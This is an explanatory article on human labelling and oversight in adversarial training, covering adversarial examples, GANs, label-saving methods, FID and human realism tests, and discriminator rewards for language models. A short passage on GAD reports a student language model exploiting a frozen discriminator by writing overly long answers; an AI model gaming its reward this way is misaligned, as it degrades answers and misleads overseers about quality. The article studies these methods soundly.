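# Human labelling and oversight in adversarial training of machine learning systems

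## What is adversarial training, and where do people come into it?

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine learning model harder to fool. Developers train the model on inputs that a person or program has designed to make it err, each labelled with the right answer. A model that reads handwritten digits might train on images with a few pixels changed to mislead it, and a spam filter on messages reworded to slip past it. The method began with image recognition in 2013 and 2014. Developers now use versions of it on language models, the systems behind chatbots, where the misleading input is typically a request worded to get a reply that the model should refuse to give.

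Much of this work is automatic, and a program can make thousands of misleading inputs overnight without supervision. People are involved mainly because training requires correct answers, which a program cannot always supply. How far the human share can shrink is unsettled, and the answer differs between parts of the work.

### Classifiers, labels, losses and gradients

A classifier, the simplest model to think about, sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. A spam filter is a classifier with two categories. It learns from training examples, each with an answer attached, called a label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy and glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes such labels as "often human-generated". A user's click on "report spam" is a label, and so is a paid worker's judgement of an old email.

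The classifier contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which together turn an input into an answer. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model currently is. The loss is small when the filter gives a spam message a high spam score and large when it gives the same message a low one. The training program calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each parameter were increased slightly. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss and repeats the process with the next batch of messages, many thousands of times. Afterwards, the developers test the filter on mail not used in training and put it to use.

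An attacker can use the same kind of calculation to raise the loss instead of lowering it. The attacker leaves the parameters unchanged, computes the gradient with respect to the input (for a picture, its pixels), and changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the loss. A few such steps are often enough to produce an adversarial example, which is an input designed to make the model give a wrong answer. The change to the input is called a perturbation. In this basic form, the attack needs a label just as training does, because the loss can't be computed without something to count as the right answer.

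### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made barely visible changes to pictures that a neural network had classified correctly, and the network then classified them differently. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the effect with a panda that the network identifies correctly in the original photograph but not in a copy that looks identical to a person.

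Szegedy and colleagues also trained on these examples, mixing a pool of them into the ordinary training set and continually replacing part of the pool with new ones. Making the examples took a lot of computation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found a method that needed much less, which made adversarial training practical. They kept generating new examples against the current version of the model, so that training did not keep targeting weaknesses the model no longer had.

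Szegedy and colleagues noted that computer vision already had a related practice called hard-negative mining, in which developers find the training examples that a model gets wrong and give them more weight in the next round. The difference matters for human work because hard-negative mining selects examples that already have labels, whereas adversarial training creates new inputs that no person has looked at.

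The other meaning dates from the same year, when Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator makes new examples, such as pictures of faces, from random numbers, and the discriminator estimates whether a given picture is real or generated. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to tell the two kinds of picture apart and updating the generator to make the discriminator err. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two networks to counterfeiters and police, each improving because the other does. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the discriminator as performing a statistical test of whether two sets of data came from the same source, and the generator as learning from the result.

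People confused GANs with adversarial examples from the start. Goodfellow and colleagues noted this in the published version of the GAN paper and explained that an adversarial example comes from altering a classifier's input directly, and is not a means of training a model that generates data. The term "adversarial training" is still used for both ideas. *Generative Models* (2026) covers GANs under the heading "Adversarial Training" and traces the word "adversarial" to the competition between the networks. It is safer to use "adversarial training" for training a model on inputs made to cause it to err, and "GAN training" for the contest between generator and discriminator.

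Another difference is that in the original GAN scheme the developers want the generator, which tries to fool the other model, while in adversarial training they want the model that someone is trying to fool.

Generative adversarial networks and adversarial training of classifiers also rely on people differently. In a generative adversarial network, the program automatically labels each picture "real" or "generated" for the discriminator, based on where the picture came from. These labels don't describe what the picture shows. Adversarial training of a classifier needs labels that describe content, such as "panda" or "spam", and a person usually had to supply them at some point.

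### One loop for both

For all that, a single loop describes both procedures, though it fits GAN training more loosely.

1. Make a hard example. The maker may be a generator, a program that follows the gradient, a person, or an attacker model, which is a model that developers have trained or prompted to produce inputs that make another model fail.
2. Attach a label. A person can write it, or a program can copy it from the ordinary input that it altered. Another model can also assign it, and the result is then a pseudo-label. In GAN training the label is simply "generated".
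3. Decide whether the example is valid and whether the model failed on it. A valid example is one whose attached label people still accept as correct.
4. Update the model, using the loss and the gradient. GAN training updates both networks.
5. Test again, on examples that the model has not trained on. For classifiers the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Then return to the first step, because the updated model has different weak points.

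The third step is the easiest to skip. During GAN training, nobody checks whether a generated face is plausible, and the discriminator's estimate is the only test. Plausibility matters again if somebody wants to use the generator's output as synthetic data, meaning training examples made by a generative model. In adversarial training on images, validity is commonly assumed, and the program checks only whether the classifier's answer changed.

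### A spam message in the loop

For example, a spam filter blocks a message that reads, "You have won a £500 voucher. Click here within 24 hours to claim it." A worker marked this message as spam before the loop began, which is an example of labelling, the first human job.

Now an attacking program respells "won" with a zero and adds two sentences from somebody's meeting notes at the bottom. Spammers were already padding their mail with innocent words by 2004. The filter lets the new version through. The program copies the label "spam" from the original, and the message is ready for the training set without anyone having read it.

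The second job, judging, is to decide whether the copied label still fits the edited message. Here a reader would agree that it does, because the message still offers a fake prize and a link, so the example is valid and the filter failed. If the program had kept editing until only the meeting notes remained, the filter would be right to pass the message. The copied label would still be "spam", though, and training on it would push the filter towards blocking ordinary office mail. The edits might also leave a string of characters that nobody can read, for which neither label makes sense.

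The third job is correcting, which involves much more than fixing labels. Suppose the developers retrain the filter on a valid failure, labelled as spam, then test it on newly edited spam and on ordinary mail. The filter catches the prize messages, but it also blocks a shop receipt because the receipt mentions a voucher. Somebody has to notice this and decide whether to fix wrong labels, add genuine receipts to the training set, forbid the attacking program from making certain edits, or accept a few lost receipts. The last option depends on how much annoyance the filter's users will tolerate.

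The three jobs are worth separating, even though one person may do them all in an afternoon, because a machine can take over one without taking over the others. For example, copying the label saved a worker from labelling the edited message, but it didn't show that the copied label was correct.

For chatbots, developers rely heavily on red teaming, in which people or models deliberately try to make a system fail so that its developers can fix the failure. Vassilev and colleagues define it as a structured search for flaws and vulnerabilities, often by adversarial methods. The tester sends a request, the chatbot writes several paragraphs, and someone has to decide whether the whole reply was acceptable, rather than choose from a short list of categories. A judge model, which classifies whether another model's output is a failure, can replace the person. Developers then report an attack success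 rate, the share of attempted goals for which the human or model judge decides that the attack worked. This rate depends on how strict the judge is, even for the same conversations.

### What makes an answer wrong

The spam example assumed that the message had a correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls the source of that label the labelling oracle. Formally, the oracle is a rule that gives every possible input its true label, or puts it in a "garbage class" if nobody could sensibly label it, such as a scribble among handwritten digits. The classifier's task is to match the oracle's labels on rare and odd inputs as well as ordinary ones. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input that someone has made so that the model's label differs from the oracle's.

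Without an oracle, "error" has no meaning. The filter passed both the padded prize message and the bare meeting notes, and nothing inside the filter marks either answer as a mistake. An observer who knows only what the filter did can report that an edit changed its answer, but not whether the answer was wrong before or after the edit.

Nobody can look up the oracle's labels. Tramèr and colleagues note that the broad definition has proved hard to work with for this reason, and that researchers usually study a narrower one. These researchers allow only small changes to an input whose label they know, and they assume that the label stays the same. Szegedy and colleagues made this assumption explicit for images, stating that tiny perturbations do not normally change what a picture shows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy likened adversarial training to active learning, in which the learner can request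 labels for new examples, except that a simple rule replaces the human labeller by copying the label from a nearby point.

This saves a lot of labelling, since one human label can serve for any number of altered copies. Someone must still decide how large a change can be before the copied label can no longer be trusted. For pictures, that depends on how people see, and the model under attack is a poor guide to human vision.

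To get the oracle's actual verdict, researchers ask several people and combine their answers. Tramèr and colleagues counted an altered image as having a new label only if more than 70% of their labellers agreed on it. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), ten people labelled 500 altered inputs, and the most common answer for each became its label. The researchers compared these labels with ones that an algorithm had copied from the starting inputs. The oracle's verdict can therefore depend on the voting rule. If six people out of ten read a smudged 3 as a 5, the image is a 5 by the most common answer, but the change does not count under the 70% rule.

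The oracle need not be a person. A calculator can check sums, and automatic tests can partly check computer code. For pictures and messages, the right answer depends on what people see or want. Spam is especially difficult because one subscriber may welcome a newsletter that annoys another, so the filter's developers have to decide whose judgement to use before they can count its errors.

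## Can a GAN reduce the number of human labels a model needs?

A GAN can reduce the number of human labels a model needs by a factor of ten or more in some tasks, provided that the developers have plenty of unlabelled examples. The model always needs some labels, because GAN training doesn't connect a picture with the name of what it shows.

### The objective and its two updates

Write D(x) for the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that an example x is real, and G(z) for the example that the generator makes from random numbers z. Goodfellow and colleagues defined a single quantity that the discriminator's updates raise and the generator's updates lower:

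V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real examples in the first term and over random numbers in the second. The first term is high when real examples get scores near 1, and the second is high when generated examples get scores near 0.

Training the discriminator to perfection before every change to the generator would take too much computation, and with limited data it would overfit. The two networks therefore take turns:

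1. The program turns a batch of random numbers into generated examples and draws an equal number of real ones.
2. It adjusts the discriminator's parameters slightly in the direction that raises V. This step can run several times per round, but Goodfellow and colleagues ran it once, the cheapest choice.
3. It draws new random numbers and adjusts the generator's parameters to lower the second term, leaving the discriminator unchanged.

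Early in training, the discriminator rejects nearly everything the generator makes, so the second term gives the generator very little gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended training the generator to maximize log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point but gives a much stronger gradient at the start.

### What the discriminator's score means

Hold the generator fixed and suppose that the discriminator could be any function at all. Let p_data(x) be the density of the real data at x, roughly how common examples like x are, and let p_gen(x) be the same for the generator's output. The contribution of x to V is

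p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_gen(x) · log(1 − D(x))

The value of D at one x has no effect on the contribution of any other, so it is enough to find the best value for each x separately. Differentiating with respect to D(x) and setting the result to zero gives

p_data(x) / D(x) = p_gen(x) / (1 − D(x))

which rearranges to

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

For example, if the real density at some picture is 0.6 and the generator's is 0.2, the best score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. In an equal mixture of real and generated pictures, three out of four pictures like this one would be real. If the generator matches the data exactly, the two densities are equal, so the best score is 1/2 everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator does best exactly when it matches the data, assuming networks of unlimited capacity.

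The formula depends only on two densities, not on what the picture shows. Suppose a collection of animal photographs includes many huskies that somebody has labelled "wolf". An ordinary GAN never receives the labels. Some GANs do, but their densities are those of picture-and-label pairs, so the best score for a husky labelled "wolf" depends only on how often that pair appears in the collection and in the generator's output. If the generator repeated the mistake at the same rate, the pair would score 1/2, the same as a correctly labelled wolf. The discriminator measures resemblance to the data, mistakes included, so it can't identify a wrong label that is common in the data.

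### A discriminator that also names the class

The discriminator still has to learn a lot about pictures to do its job, and researchers have tried to put that knowledge to use in classification. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, gave the discriminator K + 1 possible answers: the K real classes, such as the ten digits, and one more for "generated". Odena (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Generative Adversarial Networks*, used the same extra class. Semi-supervised learning means training on a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones, and here each kind of example has its own loss:

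- For a labelled real picture, the loss is −log p(correct class), where p is the model's probability for that class given that the picture is real.
- For an unlabelled real picture, it is −log(1 − p(generated)).
- For a generated picture, it is −log p(generated).

If D(x) is 1 − p(generated), the losses for unlabelled and generated pictures add up to the ordinary GAN objective with its sign reversed. Training on an unlabelled picture of a 7 therefore shifts probability from "generated" to the ten digits as a group, but only labelled pictures teach the network which digit is right. The hope is that a network that has learned to recognise real digits needs fewer labelled ones to sort them. Salimans and colleagues said they did not fully understand how the generator and the classifier affect each other in this arrangement.

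They tested it on three standard sets of small images, hiding most of the labels. The results below are averages over repeated random choices of which labels to keep.

| Data set | Test error, with the number of labels used |
|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 16.8% (20), 2.2% (50), 0.9% (100), 0.9% (200) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18.4% (500), 8.1% (1,000), 6.2% (2,000) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 21.8% (1,000), 19.6% (2,000), 18.6% (4,000), 17.7% (8,000) |

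MNIST has 60,000 labelled training images, so getting an error below 1% with 100 labels greatly reduces the number of labels needed. With only 20 labels, two for each digit, the method made 1,677 errors on average. The count varied by about 450 between draws of the labelled images, presumably because one unusual example has a large effect when each digit has only two.

It's less clear that the adversarial contest itself accounts for the saving in labels. On house numbers with 1,000 labels, the GAN halved the lowest earlier error rate in the comparison, from 16.6%. On MNIST with 100 labels, however, it made 93 errors against 96 for a generative model trained without an adversary, and on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels its lead over the next method was smaller than the variation between its own runs. Much of the saving seems to come from using unlabelled pictures, which other methods can also do.

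The method also relies on human work that the label counts don't include. The loss for unlabelled pictures is correct only if every picture belongs to one of the K classes. That was true in these experiments because people had already sorted the data sets, and the researchers had hidden the labels. The researchers also chose labelled examples that were balanced between classes, which is hard without knowing each picture's class. A developer who starts with pictures from the web would first need a person or another model to remove everything that is not a digit.

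Salimans and colleagues also found that the classifier was worse when the generator's images were more convincing. One version of their generator produced digits that crowd workers could hardly tell from real ones. Another, which they trained to match the average internal features of real images, produced obviously fake digits, but the classifier trained alongside it was clearly better.

### Pictures that come with their annotations

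A GAN can save more labour when each label takes longer to make. In semantic segmentation, the label is a map that assigns every pixel to a part, such as "wheel" or "left eyebrow", and drawing one can take a person half an hour or more. In *DatasetGAN*, Zhang, Ling and colleagues used a GAN to produce pictures together with their maps. They reasoned that a generator must internally distinguish a wheel from a door to draw convincing cars, so a few hand-drawn maps should be enough to extract that distinction. Their procedure has six steps.

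1. Take a generator trained on unlabelled photographs of one kind of object. Zhang and colleagues used StyleGAN, an existing GAN that makes very realistic pictures.
2. Generate pictures, and have a computer vision expert pick a small, varied set of them.
3. Have an annotator outline and name every part in those pictures. One experienced person did all of this work, at about 19 minutes for each human head.
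4. For each pixel in the labelled pictures, collect the 5,056 numbers that StyleGAN's internal layers computed for it, and train ten small classifiers to predict the part's name from those numbers. StyleGAN itself does not change.
5. Generate 10,000 new pictures and let the ten classifiers vote on every pixel, which gives each picture a map. Discard the tenth of the pictures on which the classifiers disagree most.
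6. Train an ordinary segmentation network on the result and test it on real photographs.

The table compares this with two ways of using the same hand-labelled pictures directly. Transfer learning starts from a network already trained for segmentation on a large general data set and retrains its last layer. The semi-supervised method also learns from unlabelled real photographs. The score is mean intersection over union, which is the area where the prediction and the human's map agree on a part, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over all the parts. A perfect score is 100.

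| Real test photographs | Hand-labelled training pictures | Transfer learning | Semi-supervised | DatasetGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 12 parts | 16 | 24.9 | 28.7 | 45.6 |
| Cars, 20 parts | 16 | 33.9 | 44.5 | 62.3 |
| Faces, 34 parts | 16 | 45.8 | 48.2 | 53.5 |
| Birds, 11 parts | 30 | 21.3 | 25.0 | 36.8 |
| Cats, 16 parts | 30 | 21.6 | 24.9 | 31.3 |
| Bedrooms, 19 types of object | 40 | 22.5 | 30.2 | 36.8 |

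Zhang and colleagues also compared DatasetGAN with full supervision. On the 12-part cars, DatasetGAN with 25 hand-labelled pictures did about as well as full supervision with 2,600 labelled photographs. On an easier version with five parts, full supervision was slightly ahead, at 59.4 against 57.7, but DatasetGAN led by 1.3 points on cars from a different collection. DatasetGAN was much worse at locating points on birds, such as the tip of the beak, and found 32% of them under the strictest tolerance, compared with 54% for full supervision.

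The annotation took roughly five hours per data set. Zhang and colleagues estimate that crowd workers would need over 3,200 hours to draw 10,000 maps in the same detail. The five hours exclude some human work, however. An expert chose which pictures to label, and with 19 labelled pictures the score was 46.7, compared with 44.4 for a random selection. The annotator also labelled 20 real photographs for each of the most detailed tests, which for faces is more than the 16 pictures used in training.

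The annotator could label only what the generator produced. StyleGAN's birds had blurred or missing legs, which the annotator complained about, and the finished data set contained almost no leg labels. The final network then got legs, among other parts, wrong on real photographs of birds.

Zhang and colleagues used the disagreement among the ten classifiers to filter out the generator's failures, because they found that the discriminator's score was not a reliable sign of failure. This filtering raised the 12-part car score from 44.6 to 45.6. Discarding more pictures lowered the score again because the remaining ones were less varied.

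### Class labels for a tenth of the pictures

The GAN itself can also use labels. In a class-conditional GAN, the generator receives the name of a class along with the random numbers, and the discriminator scores how closely a picture resembles real pictures of that class. BigGAN, the leading class-conditional GAN in 2019, used the labels of all of the roughly 1.3 million training photographs in ImageNet, which cover a thousand classes.

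Researchers usually evaluate such a generator with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They feed real and generated pictures through an existing image classifier and compare the averages and spread of its internal features. A lower FID is better. In *High-Fidelity Image Generation With Fewer Labels*, Lucic, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) measured 8.4 for BigGAN with all the labels and about 25 for the same design with none, so the labels clearly helped. They then tried to keep that benefit with fewer labels.

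*Reducing the Need for Labeled Data in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Lučić and Ritter, 2019) describes a way to train a GAN when only a fraction of the photographs have labels. The researchers first trained a network to tell whether a program had rotated each photograph by a quarter, half or three-quarter turn, or not at all. The program made the rotation, so it already knows the answer and no person has to supply it. Lučić and Ritter explain that a network has to recognise the main objects in a picture to do this well. At the same time, a simple classifier learned the thousand class names from the labelled photographs. It then assigned pseudo-labels to the training photographs, and the GAN trained on those. Adding the rotation task to the discriminator as well improved the results further.

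Lucic and colleagues' GAN matched BigGAN's FID with 10% of ImageNet's labels and did better with 20%. When they used only the labelled 10% of the photographs, GAN training collapsed in every run, so the unlabelled photographs were essential. Ten percent of ImageNet's labels is still about 130,000 human decisions.

The pseudo-labels were often wrong. With 10% of the human labels, the classifier labelled only 63% of test photographs correctly. One likely reason this did so little damage is that most mistakes were near misses, since the correct label was among the classifier's five best guesses 84% of the time. Another is that FID compares the whole pool of generated pictures with the whole pool of real ones and ignores which class was requested. If a user requests a wolf and the generator returns a good husky, FID doesn't detect the mistake.

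Lucic and colleagues aimed to generate better images with fewer labels, and said they were not trying to build a better classifier. A different test is needed to find out whether the images would help train a classifier.

### Training on GAN pictures alone

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, replaced every photograph in ImageNet's training set with a picture of the same class generated by BigGAN-deep, a version of BigGAN. They trained a standard classifier on the generated pictures and tested it on real photographs. It named the correct class 42.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a classifier trained on real photographs. The correct class was among its top five guesses 65.9% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the classifier trained on real photographs.

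BigGAN-deep was trained on the full set of labelled photographs, so this experiment saved no labels. Even with that advantage, the pictures it generated could not replace the originals.

The main problem seems to be a lack of variety in the samples rather than poor picture quality, since they looked nearly photographic. Users of BigGAN can restrict the random numbers to a narrow range, which gives cleaner but more uniform pictures. With the narrowest range that Ravuri and Vinyals tried, the classifier's accuracy fell to 5.1%. Widening the range raised accuracy up to a point, and the 42.7% comes from the best setting.

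The classifier mislabelled every real photograph of a balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener or spatula. On six other classes, including red fox and strawberry, it was slightly more accurate than when trained on real data.

A GAN can easily leave such gaps because the generator's update uses only pictures it has just made. If the generator never makes a certain kind of balloon, real pictures of that kind affect the update only through the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that a generator can collapse, turning many different random numbers into the same picture. Other kinds of image model train by raising the probability they assign to each real training picture, which directly penalises leaving one out. Ravuri and Vinyals tested two such models. One, VQ-VAE-2, reached 54.8%, compared with 42.7% for BigGAN-deep, even though VQ-VAE-2 had a far worse FID.

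FID was a poor guide to how well a GAN's images would train a classifier. The BigGAN-deep setting with the best FID did not train the best classifier, and across settings FID and classifier performance were almost uncorrelated. This is a reason for caution about the tenfold saving in labels, which Lucic and colleagues measured mainly by FID. A GAN that matches BigGAN's FID may not match it as a source of training data, and BigGAN itself was not a good source.

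Adding GAN pictures to the real photographs barely helped. The largest gain in top-five accuracy was about 0.2 percentage points, and it came from the clean, uniform pictures that had done worst when they replaced the photographs. When the real photographs already supply variety, the quality of the extra pictures seems to matter more than their variety.

Differences between the tasks may explain why this result differs from DatasetGAN's, where a network trained only on generated images did as well as one trained on 2,600 real ones. DatasetGAN used a separate generator for each kind of object, while BigGAN-deep had to cover a thousand classes. A human also assigned DatasetGAN's labels after seeing the generated images. Most of the methods DatasetGAN was compared with had only a few dozen labels, so they were much easier to match than a model trained on all of ImageNet.

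Later work narrowed the gap. *This dataset does not exist* (2019) describes ways to make BigGAN's samples more diverse, which improved the classifiers trained on them. The larger gain came from diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise in many small steps and use no discriminator. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023), a classifier trained only on such pictures reached 69.2% on the same kind of test. So the shortfall in 2019 was largely a weakness of GANs rather than of generated pictures. But the diffusion models were also class-conditional, so they too needed labelled examples to learn the classes.

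### Discriminators as rewards for language models

Since 2025, several research groups have used a discriminator to provide the reward when training language models with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes an answer, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to write answers that earn high rewards. The reward usually comes from a model trained on human preferences or from a verifier, a program that checks the answer.

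Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call their version generative adversarial distillation, or GAD. Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model whose internal probabilities are not public, so the researchers had only its written answers. The student plays the generator. The discriminator reads a prompt with an answer and gives a score, and its loss for each pair of answers is

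−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the teacher's answer scores well above the student's.

Both models first warm up on the teacher's answers. In each later round, the student writes eight answers to a prompt, the discriminator scores them, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The discriminator then trains on the same answers paired with the teacher's. A GAN for pictures can pass the gradient from the discriminator straight back into the generator, but text consists of separate words that the model picks at random, and no gradient passes through that choice, so the score has to serve as a reward.

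The discriminator has to keep learning for this to work. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student learned to exploit it after around 300 training steps and began to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words), far longer than the teacher's. They saw no such failure over thousands of steps when they trained the discriminator alongside the student.

GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, graded the answers. A 14-billion-parameter student trained with GAD scored 52.1, the teacher scored 51.7, and a student simply trained on the teacher's answers scored 50.6. These differences are small, and the GAD student's answers were about a third longer than the teacher's, which may have influenced the grader. Human evaluators gave some independent support, preferring GAD's answers more than half the time in nearly all comparisons.

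Nobody labelled or ranked answers to train the student, but people typed the 200,000 training prompts on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors chat with language models. GAD also inherits whatever human labelling went into GPT-5-Chat, so it's fairer to say that it reuses labels than that it does without them.

It also inherits the teacher's mistakes, for the same reason as in the husky example. Rearranging the formula for the best discriminator gives D / (1 − D) = p_data / p_gen, which in the earlier example is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a follow-up to GAD, derives the ideal reward for this kind of training. The reward is the logarithm of the same ratio, with the teacher's answers in place of the data and the student's in place of the generator's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. An answer that the teacher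 gives three times as often as the student therefore earns about 1.1, the logarithm of 3, plus the prompt term, whether or not the answer is true.

Other groups replace the teacher model with demonstrations, which are worked answers from an expert. In this literature, an expert is any source worth imitating, whether a person or a stronger model. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train a critic to pick out the expert's answer when it is paired with the model's, and train the model to make this difficult. Compared with other methods that need no verifier, theirs raised accuracy by 13.7% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and by 8.2% on a set of mathematics problems. In poetry writing, it raised the rate at which the model's poems beat expert poems by 19.1%. The method needs no labels on the model's answers, but it does need expert answers, which take more work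 to write than one-word labels.

A discriminator trained on expert demonstrations can often tell an expert's text from a model's by style, regardless of whether the reasoning is sound. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes grouping the model's reasoning with the expert's as positive examples when both reach the same answer. The negative examples are the model's reasoning when the answers differ and expert reasoning into which the researchers have inserted errors. Both groups then contain both styles, so style alone no longer separates them. The expert's final answer serves as an imperfect label, since faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer.

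*Right in the Right Way* (2026) goes back to using a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct, and adds a discriminator that learns from human demonstrations and rewards answers that resemble what people write. People still have to supply the demonstrations, and the method only suits tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

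## Who checks whether generated data are fit to train on?

A GAN can generate hundreds of thousands of examples, far too many for people to inspect individually. Developers usually compute a score for the whole collection and sometimes ask people to judge a sample. Both checks can miss faults that matter for training, so some researchers have people label or correct generated examples before a model trains on them.

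### Why the discriminator's score is not enough

A GAN's discriminator learns only to separate real data from the output of its own generator, so its score is a poor check on whether generated data are fit to train on. A score near 1/2 can mean that the generator matches the data well or that the discriminator is too weak to detect the difference. Scores from two GANs are also not comparable, because each discriminator has trained against a different generator.

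Rare types of example are especially easy to lose. Suppose that 1% of a collection of chest X-rays show an unusual fracture, and that the generator reproduces the other 99% perfectly but never makes a fracture. A perfect discriminator would then give an X-ray without a fracture a score of 0.99 / (0.99 + 1), or about 0.497, instead of the 0.5 it would give if nothing were missing. A real discriminator, trained on a limited number of examples, probably would not detect that difference. Each generated X-ray looks fine on its own, because the only fault is that the X-rays with fractures are missing.

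The discriminator also misses wrong labels that are common in the real data, like those of the huskies labelled "wolf".

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID, the score that Lucic and colleagues used to compare GANs. A program passes 50,000 generated pictures and a set of real ones through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. For each picture it records 2,048 numbers, called features, that the network computes just before naming a class. It then compares the two sets of features:

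FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated pictures. Σ_r and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the real and generated pictures both have an average of 5, but the standard deviation is 2 for the real ones and 1 for the generated ones, the FID is 0 + 1 = 1. FID therefore penalises a lack of variety as well as pictures that look wrong.

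To test FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of celebrities by increasing amounts, using noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and also replaced some photographs with unrelated pictures from ImageNet. FID rose with the damage every time, while an older measure, the Inception Score, sometimes stayed flat or moved the wrong way. They described FID as consistent with human judgement, but these tests only compared it with damage whose severity they had set themselves, which is easier than ranking the varied faults of real generators.

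FID is not much better than the discriminator at detecting that the fractures are missing. Leaving out 1% of the X-rays moves the average by only a hundredth of the difference between those X-rays and the rest, and the formula squares that shift. The formula also doesn't use labels.

### Asking people whether a picture looks real

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) sets up a standard test of how well people can tell generated pictures from real ones. In the cheaper of its two versions, each person judges whether each of 100 pictures, 50 real and 50 generated, is real, with no time limit. The score is the share they get wrong, so 50% means they do no better than guessing. The other version shows each picture for between a tenth of a second and a second, and adjusts the time to find the shortest exposure at which people can still tell real from generated. Participants first had to pass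 a qualifying round by correctly sorting at least 65% of the real pictures and at least 65% of the generated ones.

With 30 people per GAN, the cheaper test cost about $60 and the timed one about $360. Both ranked the GANs in the same order. The table shows the cheaper test's results on faces. "Narrow" means the researchers restricted the range of the generator's random numbers, as Ravuri and Vinyals did with BigGAN.

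| GAN | Training photographs | Pictures people misjudged | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, narrow | Small celebrity faces | 50.7% | 131.7 |
| ProGAN | Small celebrity faces | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| BEGAN | Small celebrity faces | 10.0% | 67.7 |
| WGAN-GP | Small celebrity faces | 3.8% | 43.6 |
| StyleGAN, narrow | Large portraits | 27.6% | 13.8 |
| StyleGAN, full range | Large portraits | 19.0% | 4.4 |

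Zhou and colleagues found almost no relation between the two columns. The rank correlation was −0.029, where −1 would mean that a lower FID always went with pictures that fooled people more often. But the comparison covers only six GANs, and the result depends heavily on the first row, which has both the most convincing faces and by far the worst FID. Without that row, the correlation is −0.8.

The last two rows are more informative because they come from the same network. Narrowing the range made the portraits more convincing but the FID three times worse. The worse FID at least partly reflects a real loss of variety, which someone judging one face at a time is unlikely to notice.

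In a much larger test, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, recruited 1,036 people to judge 41 generative models trained on four sets of photographs, and collected over 207,000 judgements. Each person practised on 40 pictures and then judged 200 more, half of them real, learning after every answer whether it was right. At least 25 people tested each model. At the median pay and time, this cost roughly £50 per model, so cost alone is a weak reason to leave people out.

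FID had no strong correlation with people's error rate except on CIFAR-10, the set of very small pictures. Diffusion models fooled people more often than GANs did on every set except faces, where the two were about equal. Even so, GANs often had the better FID. Stein and colleagues concluded that differences in variety could not explain this.

Stein and colleagues mostly blamed the Inception features. In portraits, the areas that influenced FID most were typically outside the face, and in bedroom images they covered a single object. When the researchers put features from DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million images without class labels, into the same formula, the scores agreed with people much better. This is good evidence that a program can do much of the judging of realism, at least for everyday photographs, although it took a very large human study to find out which features to trust.

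### Realistic pictures can still be poor training data

Even a score that matched human judgement perfectly would measure realism, not usefulness for training. Salimans and colleagues got a better classifier from obviously fake digits than from convincing ones. Stein and colleagues likewise caution about their own work that the best score may not identify the best pictures for training a classifier. One of their diffusion models fooled people more often with a setting that made the pictures within each class more alike.

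Copying is another fault that realism tests can't reveal. A generator that reproduced its training photographs exactly would fool human judges and have an excellent FID, but would add nothing to the training set. Stein and colleagues found that most of the models trained on CIFAR-10 produced exact copies, but they found no conclusive evidence of exact copying on the three larger data sets. None of the three automatic measures of copying they tried was reliable. They recommend searching directly for near-identical pairs of pictures, which is laborious because someone has to tune the threshold by hand for each model and data set.

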